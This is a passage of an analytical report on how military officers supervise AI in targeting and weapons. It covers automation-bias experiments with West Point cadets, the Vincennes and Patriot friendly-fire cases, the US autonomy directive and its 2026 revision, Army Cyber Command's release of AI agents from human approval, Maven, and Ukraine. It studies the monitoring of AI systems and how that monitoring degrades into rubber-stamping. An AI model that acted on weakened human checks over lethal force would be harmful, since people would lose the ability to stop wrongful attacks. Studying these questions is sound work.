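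### Comparing ranks, roles and questions

The table sets these studies beside the earlier ones. It leaves out the British study of human augmentation.

| Study | Respondents | Date of survey | System described | Control compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turunen and Keinonen | Finnish general staff officer students | 2023 and 2025 | AI for orders, data collection and the operational picture | No position in the loop specified |
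| Lushenko, conjoint | US war college officers | October 2023 | AI-enabled battlefield technology | Manual, mixed-initiative or full autonomy |
| Galliott and Wyatt | Australian officer cadets | 2019 | Lethal robots in a combat team | Four levels, from operator control to self-tasking |
| Verdiesen and colleagues | Dutch defence staff, military and civilian | 2017 or earlier | Armed drones and autonomous weapons | Human-operated or autonomous |
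| Mezzacappa and colleagues | Mostly US soldiers, ranks not reported | 2023–24 | Lethal autonomous weapons and other robots | Open answers, from no use to full autonomy |
| Macdonald and Schneider | US strike controllers and observers | 2014–15 | Crewed aircraft and drones | A human pilot in both cases |

Only the Finnish and war college samples consist of officers approaching senior command. Both groups favoured some human involvement, but the Americans rated their trust in specific technologies, while the Finns mostly rated general statements about what AI should do. The Dutch and US Army results do not separate officers from other respondents, so they cannot show whether attitudes to supervision change with rank.

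The Australian cadets and the American soldiers are the closest match in role, since both considered lethal robots in ground combat. Both groups put accuracy and the safety of their own side near the top of their concerns, even though the surveys were more than four years apart and many of the Americans had just taken part in a field exercise. This makes it less likely that the cadets' priorities came only from inexperience.

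People close to the fighting may have particular reasons for caution. Australian Army cadets were less willing than Navy and Air Force cadets to deploy with the area-bound robot, American soldiers expected to have to stay near an AI weapon and watch it, and ground controllers wanted a pilot overhead when the enemy was near. Staff officers who never stand in front of the weapon might accept a more distant supervisor. None of the researchers tested this directly by asking headquarters staff and front-line troops the same question about the same weapon.

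Wording alone could explain some of the apparent disagreements between the surveys. Galliott and Wyatt presented the robot as part of the cadet's team, which may have lowered willingness, since the American soldiers did not see such machines as teammates or "battle buddies". Lushenko's officers could rate a setting between manual operation and full autonomy, and they trusted it most. The Dutch respondents had no such option, so their greater unease about autonomous weapons is compatible with the American preference for shared control.

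The answer format also affects the results. Macdonald and Schneider's respondents chose between crewed aircraft and drones, so a controller who slightly preferred a crewed aircraft counted as much as one who would never call in a drone. A majority of almost 90 per cent could therefore consist largely of mild preferences. On a five-point trust scale like Lushenko's, the same people might have rated the two aircraft less than a point apart.

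## West Point cadets checking an algorithm's advice, 2025

A human supervisor can prevent a wrongful attack only by noticing the machine's mistake and acting in time. The surveys measured how much supervision officers and cadets want, but not how well they would supervise. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report an experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point that measured something close to this. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 (44.6 per cent) completed the experiment online.

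Horowitz and Kahn had already run the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. For comparison with the West Point cadets, the researchers used only the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

### A second opinion on ten aircraft

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed three features that distinguished the two: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The experiment then ran as follows:

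1. In five practice rounds, participants identified aircraft without a time limit and learned immediately whether they were right.
2. In ten further rounds, five easier and five harder, they had 7 or 10 seconds and a partly obscured view. Some of the harder rounds hid one feature completely.
3. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A note described the source as extensively tested and trained for these conditions, or as still being tested and trained.
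4. The screen reminded them of their first answer, and they kept or changed it.

In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer. In the other rounds, the experiment randomized the source of the advice, the note and whether the advice was correct, so the algorithm was right only about half the time, even when the note described it as extensively tested.

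Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues counted an instance whenever a participant switched to the algorithm's wrong answer. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative, and they counted an instance whenever a participant rejected the algorithm's correct answer. They used only the easier rounds for both measures, because those rounds let participants check the advice against the guide.

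### Fewer cadets followed wrong advice

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after any advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed after advice from AI / a human | 6.5% / 6.1% | 12.1% / 11.1% |
| Changed when the source was well tested / still in testing | 8.5% / 4.6% | 11.7% / 11.4% |
| Counted as automation bias | 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%) |
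| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 of 516 rounds (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 rounds (45.1%) |

The paper's summary statistics show higher rates of changing answers, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public.

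There are also two rates of automation bias, which differ because they have different denominators. Each participant had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so the expected number of such rounds for the cadets is

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524.

That is close to the 516 reported, and the same calculation for the public gives 1,560, close to the reported 1,592. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent therefore seem to include rounds in which the algorithm was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent cover only rounds with wrong advice, so they are the better measure of how often people failed to catch the algorithm's errors. In a simpler version of the statistical model, the gap between the groups is 10.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 18. It is fairly certain that the cadets followed wrong advice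 less often than the public, but the size of the difference is uncertain, partly because the cadets made only 20 such errors.

A more serious problem is that the measure of algorithm aversion seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it. If the algorithm was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, they were counted as averse in 229 of the roughly 258 rounds in which it was right, or 89 per cent. They cannot have rejected correct advice that often, since they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and would often have agreed with the algorithm from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer, but counting agreement as rejection is a larger flaw. The similar rates among cadets and civilians are therefore poor evidence that the two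 groups are equally averse to algorithms.

The same counts are a rough guide, but they suggest that the advice made the public less accurate. It turned about 80 wrong answers into right ones and 143 right answers into wrong ones, so a person checking an algorithm that is right half the time may do worse than a person without one. Among cadets, it corrected around 30 answers and made 20 right answers wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

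Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated than the public, meaning that how much they rely on AI more closely matches how reliable it is. They point out that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the note described the source as well tested, whereas the note made almost no difference to the public. A supervisor should pay attention to a system's testing record, but in this experiment the record had no connection with accuracy. The cadets were therefore responding sensibly to a description rather than detecting which advice was good.

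Cadets expressed slightly more trust in AI than the public did, although they followed its wrong advice less than half as often. In the experiment, stated trust did not predict whether people followed wrong advice. This is a reason for caution about the trust surveys, because an officer who reports high trust in AI may still check it carefully.

### Did training make the difference?

All West Point cadets learn about military technology and its responsible use, and the academy teaches them to work with AI tools. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training explains the result, though they accept that their data cannot prove it. The groups differed in several other ways.

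The largest difference was in skill at the task. The public scored 52 per cent in the practice round, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though they had no time limit and received feedback after every answer. They may not have understood the guide or made much effort. People who are guessing lose nothing by accepting advice, especially from a source described as extensively tested. Some of what the experiment counted as automation bias among the public may therefore have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

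The researchers adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. But five practice rounds measure skill poorly. The scores of people who guessed every time would have a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22,

and the public's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25. Most of the variation among them could be luck, so adjusting for it would remove little of any real difference in skill.

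Selection may also matter. The cadets had chosen a military career, and West Point had admitted them. Of the participating cadets, 59 per cent were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36 per cent of the public group. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the public group came from nine countries, and the statistical model did not include country as a factor. More than half of the invited cadets did not complete the experiment, and those who did may have been more conscientious.

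The cadets received 0.1 per cent of the points available in the course for finishing, whether or not their answers were right. This reward alone is unlikely to have improved their accuracy. But the request came from the person in charge of their course, which may have encouraged them to take more care than a stranger answering an online survey would.

The three years between the surveys are harder to rule out as a reason for the difference between the cadets and the public. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft from three features requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. But they also attribute part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the spread of new tools after 2022. Anyone who has used a chatbot has probably seen it give a wrong answer that sounded certain. On balance, the public in 2022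 agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets in 2025 slightly disagreed. Civilians of the cadets' age might have become just as sceptical by 2025.

The model showed no tendency for people with more knowledge and experience of AI to follow wrong advice less often, which counts against AI education as the explanation for the cadets' advantage. But Horowitz and Kahn found in earlier research that people with a little knowledge can be more prone to automation bias than people with none, and a test for a steady rise or fall could miss that pattern. The cadets' advantage could also come from general military training, which the index of AI knowledge does not measure.

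The academy could test the effect of training by giving a class on automation bias to a randomly chosen half of its new cadets, then running the experiment with all of them. Without such a test, the result is stronger evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice than that West Point taught them to resist it.

### From a short task to a long watch

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the online task, looked at one aircraft at a time and knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. An officer on the loop may watch several systems through the night and have to choose which alert to examine. Real stakes might make that officer more careful than the cadets, but the officer still could not study two screens at once.

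The cadets' job was also easier because they committed to an answer before seeing the algorithm's. A supervisor usually sees the machine's conclusion first and has to work out whether anything is wrong with it, without an independent judgement to compare it with. Armed forces could copy the experimental order by having an analyst assess a target before seeing the software's recommendation, but that would take longer, and many of these systems are meant to save time.

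The algorithm in the experiment was also wrong half the time, which gave the cadets constant reason to check it, whereas a good system may go for weeks without a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' rate of 8 per cent may therefore be too optimistic for a reliable weapon, even though its supervisor would have fewer errors to catch.

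The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about supervision is that it could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. It measured errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. The dangerous failure with a human on the loop is usually an omission, so the result is better evidence about a human in the loop than about one on the loop.

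Time pressure is easy to study. *The moral decision making during human AI interaction* describes an experiment in which participants playing drone operators had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. The researchers hypothesized that people would rely on the AI more when they had less time. A version for supervisors would also need several systems running at once and long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

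More human intervention does not always make a system safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Like Hawley, Kahn doubts that a human's presence is enough without good training, and she also wants armed forces to test the system.

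### Advice on whether to attack

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) studied decisions about whether to risk civilian lives, which are harder than identifying an aircraft because they may have no right answer. The participants, also military cadets, played drone operators and decided whether to attack after considering the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Their moral decisions changed with the AI's behaviour, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of the experiment's two AIs.

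The experiment shows that AI can influence a cadet's decision even when the cadet formally has the final say. However, a cadet who changes a moral decision is not necessarily showing automation bias. The AI might have drawn attention to a risk that the cadet had underestimated, and researchers cannot just count errors where reasonable people disagree about the right choice.

The drop in cadets' sense of responsibility is more troubling for officers who want a human to answer for lethal force. A commander remains legally responsible whatever the operator feels, but an operator who feels less responsible may check the advice less carefully. Salatino and colleagues measured cadets' decisions and feelings in a simulation, so it is unclear whether experienced drone crews would react the same way.

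### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which had left Bandar Abbas for Dubai seven minutes earlier with about 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

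The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes a different failure, in which the crew misread or ignored correct measurements. Aegis tracked the aircraft's position, speed and altitude, but people had to decide what the aircraft was. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. The crew therefore had no correct identification from the system to overrule.

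Those measurements showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. But the sailor who reported tactical information to the command team repeatedly announced that it was descending and speeding up, although his own display would have shown the opposite. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on as fact without checking the console in front of him. The investigation suggests that the explanation may be "scenario fulfillment," in which people convinced of a threat reject information that doesn't fit.

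The equipment contributed to that conviction. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a momentary identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had set the receiver's range to the airfield and had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner. The crew therefore gave too much weight to one misleading signal and too little to the accurate data that followed. Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes this combination well.

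The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats when he learned of the aircraft, and he fired at it less than five minutes later. He used "command by negation", a naval practice in which subordinates act on their own initiative unless the commander objects. He therefore supervised his officers much as a human on the loop supervises a machine, and he relied on their summary. The large screen in front of him could not show altitude. The chairman doubted that a correct altitude report would have changed the decision, while the general in charge of US Central Command thought the false report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Both views are compatible with the chairman's recommendation that the screen show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending.

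### Patriot crews in Iraq, 2003

In March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado after accepting the system's mistaken classification of it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Such missiles home in on radars, so the crew believed their own battery was under attack. The British Ministry of Defence described the troops as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology, according to The Register (2004). It also found that the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed.

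The crew relied on the software partly because of Army policy. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

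With so few real targets, even a low error rate is dangerous. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced

41,000 / 1,000 = 41

false targets, more than four for every real one. The actual record was far better than this, with two friendly aircraft shot down and three aircrew killed. But an operator who trusted every alert would still have been wrong in two of eleven engagements.

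An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that control officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had deteriorated as a result. Kahn and colleagues distinguish automation bias from an organisation instructing its people to trust a system too much, and both seem to have affected the Patriot crews. Their example complicates the hopeful reading of the West Point results. Training may well change how people supervise machines, but it can teach them either to check a machine's advice or to defer to it.

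Better training would not have solved every problem. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own battalion headquarters, so an operator who doubted the system's classification might have had no other source to consult. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and noted that this would require changes to the software and displays as well as to training.

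## Rules and practice in the United States and Ukraine, 2026

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers of weapons such as the Patriot to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed amount of human control. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the current version took effect on 25 January 2023.

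A commander can exercise judgement without approving each attack, for instance by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on and what it may attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also sets out how the armed forces can get permission to develop and field such systems, which implies that a human need not approve every attack. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy in 2023. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Annett and Giordano write that the directive mandates human involvement in every engagement, which is true only if designing or activating the weapon counts as involvement.

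The amount of scrutiny depends on who selects the targets and what the weapon is for:

| Type of weapon | Human's part | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects each target or specific group of targets | Not required |
| Operator-supervised, defending bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against equipment such as missiles | The weapon selects targets and an operator can stop it | Not required |
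| Operator-supervised, other lethal uses | The weapon selects targets and an operator can stop it | Required |
| Autonomous and lethal, without a supervisor | The weapon selects targets after a human activates it | Required |

Operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop, who must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself can therefore skip the senior review if a sailor can stop it, unless its designers also meant it to select people as targets. The area-bound robot that divided the Australian cadets would need the review. In the review, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

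The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is fairly precise. With a semi-autonomous missile, an operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks and leave the missile to find them. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, the missile is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a "specific target group" and the missile is therefore selecting the targets.

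The directive also covers the quality of supervision. Controls must show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, and give clear feedback on the system's status. DiNapoli's complaint that the loop labels set no minimum quality therefore applies less to this directive. But the directive does not define "appropriate", so two commanders could disagree about how much judgement a weapon requires and both claim to follow the rule.

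### The 2026 strategy and the revision of the directive

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" (quoted in KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Hegseth also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then ended the company's contract, and Anthropic sued.

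The strategy left the 2023 directive in force, but a supplier that accepts the new terms can no longer forbid a use that the law allows. The remaining limits come from the law and Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy.

The Pentagon is due to rewrite the directive. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators on 19 May that it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war against Iran. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that one of his examples was a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September,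 but no new version appears to have been made public by early December.

The memorandum therefore doesn't show whether the Pentagon will tighten or loosen human control. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises AI systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and clear lines of accountability, but a weapon that attacks unless someone stops it could meet that description. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more detail into law. The draft defence bill it finished in June would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and end its attacks, and that records be kept of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also forbid autonomous systems from deciding on a nuclear launch, but it endorses lethal autonomous weapons in general. Liang considers the bill's path through Congress uncertain.

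A change in targeting doctrine points more clearly towards looser control. In April the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revised manual on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the manual, and NDTV carried their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual describes current systems as having a "human in the loop", who initiates actions, and describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. It also says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

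A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. How much human control this implies depends largely on which decisions count as critical. The reply is compatible with the manual if the reply describes current practice and the manual describes a possible future.

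In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon, after surveying one official from each of the ten. Four officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage, when plans for monitoring may not yet exist. But an officer on the loop depends on somebody noticing when a system's performance changes, and these answers suggest that some projects may reach units without such checks.

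The Pentagon is planning a new command for autonomous systems. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but it remains a proposal. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on the next steps, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* gives October 2027 as the target for establishing it. The Army has already issued guidance, dated 1 October, that calls for fielding autonomous fires (artillery and similar weapons) by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such weapons would generally need the senior review unless operators select the targets.

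### Army Cyber Command decides task by task

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank heads Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks. In October 2026 he described how his headquarters decides when to stop supervising AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps by themselves. Ceder, a Military Times reporter, gives this account of the process:

1. The command assigns each agent the same work role as a human and trains it for that role.
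2. Military personnel watch the agent perform routine tasks, and every team of agents checks in with the human team daily.
3. A governance board inside the command decides whether the agent may go on performing the task without human intervention.

Eubank said that all work was still "safeguarded human-in-the-loop", which implies that the board had not yet let any agent work without human approval. But he described daily and weekly discussion of what agents should do by themselves. These officers require human approval at first but think an agent's record can make it unnecessary. The Finnish officers who wanted limits set case by case held a similar view. However, many of them were thinking about lethal force when they insisted on a human decision, whereas the agents were doing routine work.

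The weapons directive does not govern these decisions because it excludes cyberspace capabilities. That exclusion may be reasonable for an agent that sorts reports about a network's faults, but it is less reassuring for one that attacks an enemy's network, since the attack could disrupt hospitals as well as military headquarters. Ceder's report does not make clear which tasks the board was considering or what standard an agent had to meet.

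A good record under supervision is useful evidence, but it takes many tasks to establish a low error rate. Suppose an agent completes 300 checked tasks without a mistake. If the tasks are typical of its future work, the board can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about

3 / 300 = 1%.

An unsupervised agent that performed 2,000 such tasks a day could still make up to 20 mistakes daily. The earlier record would also be a poor guide if the enemy changed tactics. The board could reduce both risks by continuing to check a random sample of an agent's work after releasing the agent.

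Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months has about 125 working days, so the agent would be more than 60 times faster. This is a commander's claim, and no comparison of the quality of the work has been published, but it explains the pressure to release agents. If a human needed two weeks to check two days of an agent's output, checking would take most of the time. The command would then have to accept a slower process, check less or let the agent work alone.

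### The Maven Smart System in the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI tool for finding targets. It is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends options that a human may accept or reject. According to Kahn and colleagues, it combines data from different sources and uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the deputy defence secretary made Maven a formal, long-term programme in March 2026. It adds that developers built Maven for intelligence and targeting, so the system does not yet provide the full common operational picture that Finnish officers were asked to imagine relying on.

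Formally, Maven keeps a human in the loop by giving information to senior commanders, who make the decisions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that commanders remain in charge of every decision, but public accounts do not establish how long they spent on each recommendation, what evidence they saw or how often they rejected one.

The evidence on speed is also limited. Kahn and colleagues cite the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that US Central Command used Maven extensively against Iran to deliver in minutes information that used to take hours or days. They consider such software a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. The figures measure only how fast information reached commanders. Faster delivery could give a commander more time to question a target, or it could bring the next target sooner.

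Kahn and colleagues also report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had earlier used Maven to cut the time for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. With 20 people, it matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000. The factor of 100 may instead describe the saving in staff, since 2,000 divided by 20 is 100 and a unit that only matched the older cell's performance would not also have been 100 times faster. Either way, the smaller staff matters for supervision, because 20 people cannot check as much as 2,000.

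A US senator had "no reason to believe" that AI had helped choose targets in Iran but wanted to know for a fact, according to the Iranian Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*. She may have meant software that picks targets by itself rather than software that sorts information for people. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) still proposed questions for Congress to ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. The reports of Maven's extensive use do not establish that it contributed to any particular strike.

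Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told lawmakers that AI tools used in the war rapidly lowered the classification of secret intelligence so that drone operators could receive it. This task is not lethal in itself, but it goes well beyond routine data collection because a mistake could expose a source or leave out a detail the operators need.

### What commanders and congressional witnesses have said

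Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has been among the more cautious serving commanders. In May 2026 he told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, according to *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* in the National Herald. He expected AI to help identify targets but said human operators must remain confident that force would be used only where they intended.

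Bradley's condition is about the operator's confidence in the result, so it does not necessarily require a human to approve each shot. An operator might have that confidence in a well-tested interceptor that fires by itself, but not in a system that needs approval and offers no way to check the target. His condition is closer to Lushenko's definition of trust than to any particular human role in the loop.

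Others in his command described more modest uses. Its senior enlisted leader, Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, spoke of automating routine tasks, and the acquisition official Melissa Johnson said that AI was there to enhance operators' judgement, not replace it. Many survey respondents also preferred AI that supports people to AI that replaces them. But officers speaking in public have to consider their superiors and their audience. Because the defence secretary wants AI adopted quickly, Bradley's caution is better evidence of his own view than enthusiasm would be of another officer's.

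On 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. They spoke at a hearing on the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) programme. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported their concern that targeting could outpace human checks. An approval button proves only that somebody pressed it. Automation bias led some West Point cadets to accept wrong advice.

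The witnesses were critics giving their opinion, and they did not show that American commanders approve targets carelessly. But their argument implies that the Pentagon would need more than a log of approvals to support its assurances, because an operator who approves 99 per cent of recommendations may have excellent software or may have stopped checking. The Pentagon could find out which by adding known false targets to the queue during exercises and counting how many the operators reject. This test would not settle whether an operator who does check carefully can fairly be held responsible.

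### Ukraine: volume, losses and jamming

Ukraine uses AI under conditions that make its output harder to check. Its Avengers platform analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. Humans still validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions, and Ukrainian officials describe the software as a filter for human judgement. The opinion piece raises the concern that exhausted analysts will "rubber-stamp" what they cannot review.

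The number alone does not make this inevitable. At five minutes per target, checking all 12,000 would take

12,000 × 5 / 60 = 1,000 hours,

or the weekly work of 25 analysts on 40-hour weeks. A large army could find 25 people. The difficulty is that targets arrive in bursts, some take much longer to check, and the analysts may have other work. Many Ukrainian frontline units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength.

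The Cipher Brief says that rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza, but Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from a system called Lavender. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision came before any operator saw a target. An officer who sets a low threshold can cause many wrongful attacks even if the operators follow the procedure.

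Losses among drone crews give Ukraine a different reason to change the human's role. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Evacuating a wounded soldier can take one to three days. A typical strike by one small drone involves three to six people, according to CSIS. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country in the near term. His final aim is full autonomy.

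Moving operators back does not in itself reduce human control. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations. But remote control depends on a radio link or other connection, which Russian jamming can break. A drone that needs its pilot for navigation and aiming may then crash or drift off course. Ukraine has responded with software that helps drones navigate and recognise targets by themselves.

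Jamming is a particular problem when a human is on the loop, meaning that the weapon attacks unless a person vetoes it. If the link is lost, that person can no longer veto the attack and is out of the loop, whereas a weapon that needs approval would not attack. One compromise is for the pilot to choose the target while the link works and let the drone steer itself over the last stretch. The American directive would still class that drone as semi-autonomous, because a human selected the target.

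Ukraine has gone further in air defence. According to The Cipher Brief, its Octopus interceptor drone is designed to detect and destroy Russian drones without human approval of each interception. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could let more drones through, and more people could die. Mistakes are also likely to be less serious than in an attack on people, because a wrongly chosen target would often be another drone, though falling wreckage can still kill. This use is close to the defensive use that the American directive exempts from senior review.

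Offensive weapons that choose their own targets remain uncommon. The Cipher Brief calls full autonomy rare, and most systems keep a human in or on the loop. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, with Russia's V2U the closest. Yet the same analysis later urges the United States to hurry because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The earlier statement fits better with the analysis's description of large crews and vulnerable links. CSIS uses the later claim to support faster American experiments, but gives no example of a Russian weapon that can complete a mission by itself.

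## The officers' reasons for keeping a human supervisor, examined

Turunen and Keinonen attribute the Finnish officers' wish for human involvement to ethics, leadership and accountability. They also conclude that military necessity strongly influenced the officers' views of new technology. But necessity is a reason to use AI, and it may conflict with the reasons for supervising it. Officers who want both powerful AI and a human supervisor need sound arguments that are also compatible with each other.

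### Someone has to answer for a killing

The argument from responsibility has four premises:

1. Whenever armed forces kill, some human must be able to answer for it.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. A human can fairly answer for a killing only with enough control over it.
4. A supervisor who can approve or stop the machine's actions has enough control, and nobody else does.

If all four are true, every machine that kills needs a supervisor. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) uses an imagined atrocity to defend the demand for an answerable human. An aircraft controlled by AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned, and it has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

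Sparrow argues that armed forces owe their enemies at least the respect of having somebody accept responsibility for the decision to kill them. Relatives are entitled to know who made that decision and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify anyone responsible.

He considers three candidates for the blame and rejects each of them:

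- **The programmers** may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
- **The commander** accepted a risk, much as an officer does who fires artillery that may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison works for existing weapons but fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's order no longer determines what it attacks.
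- **The machine** could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. A machine like that would have moral claims of its own, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone a soldier's death.

The result is a responsibility gap. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be blamed.

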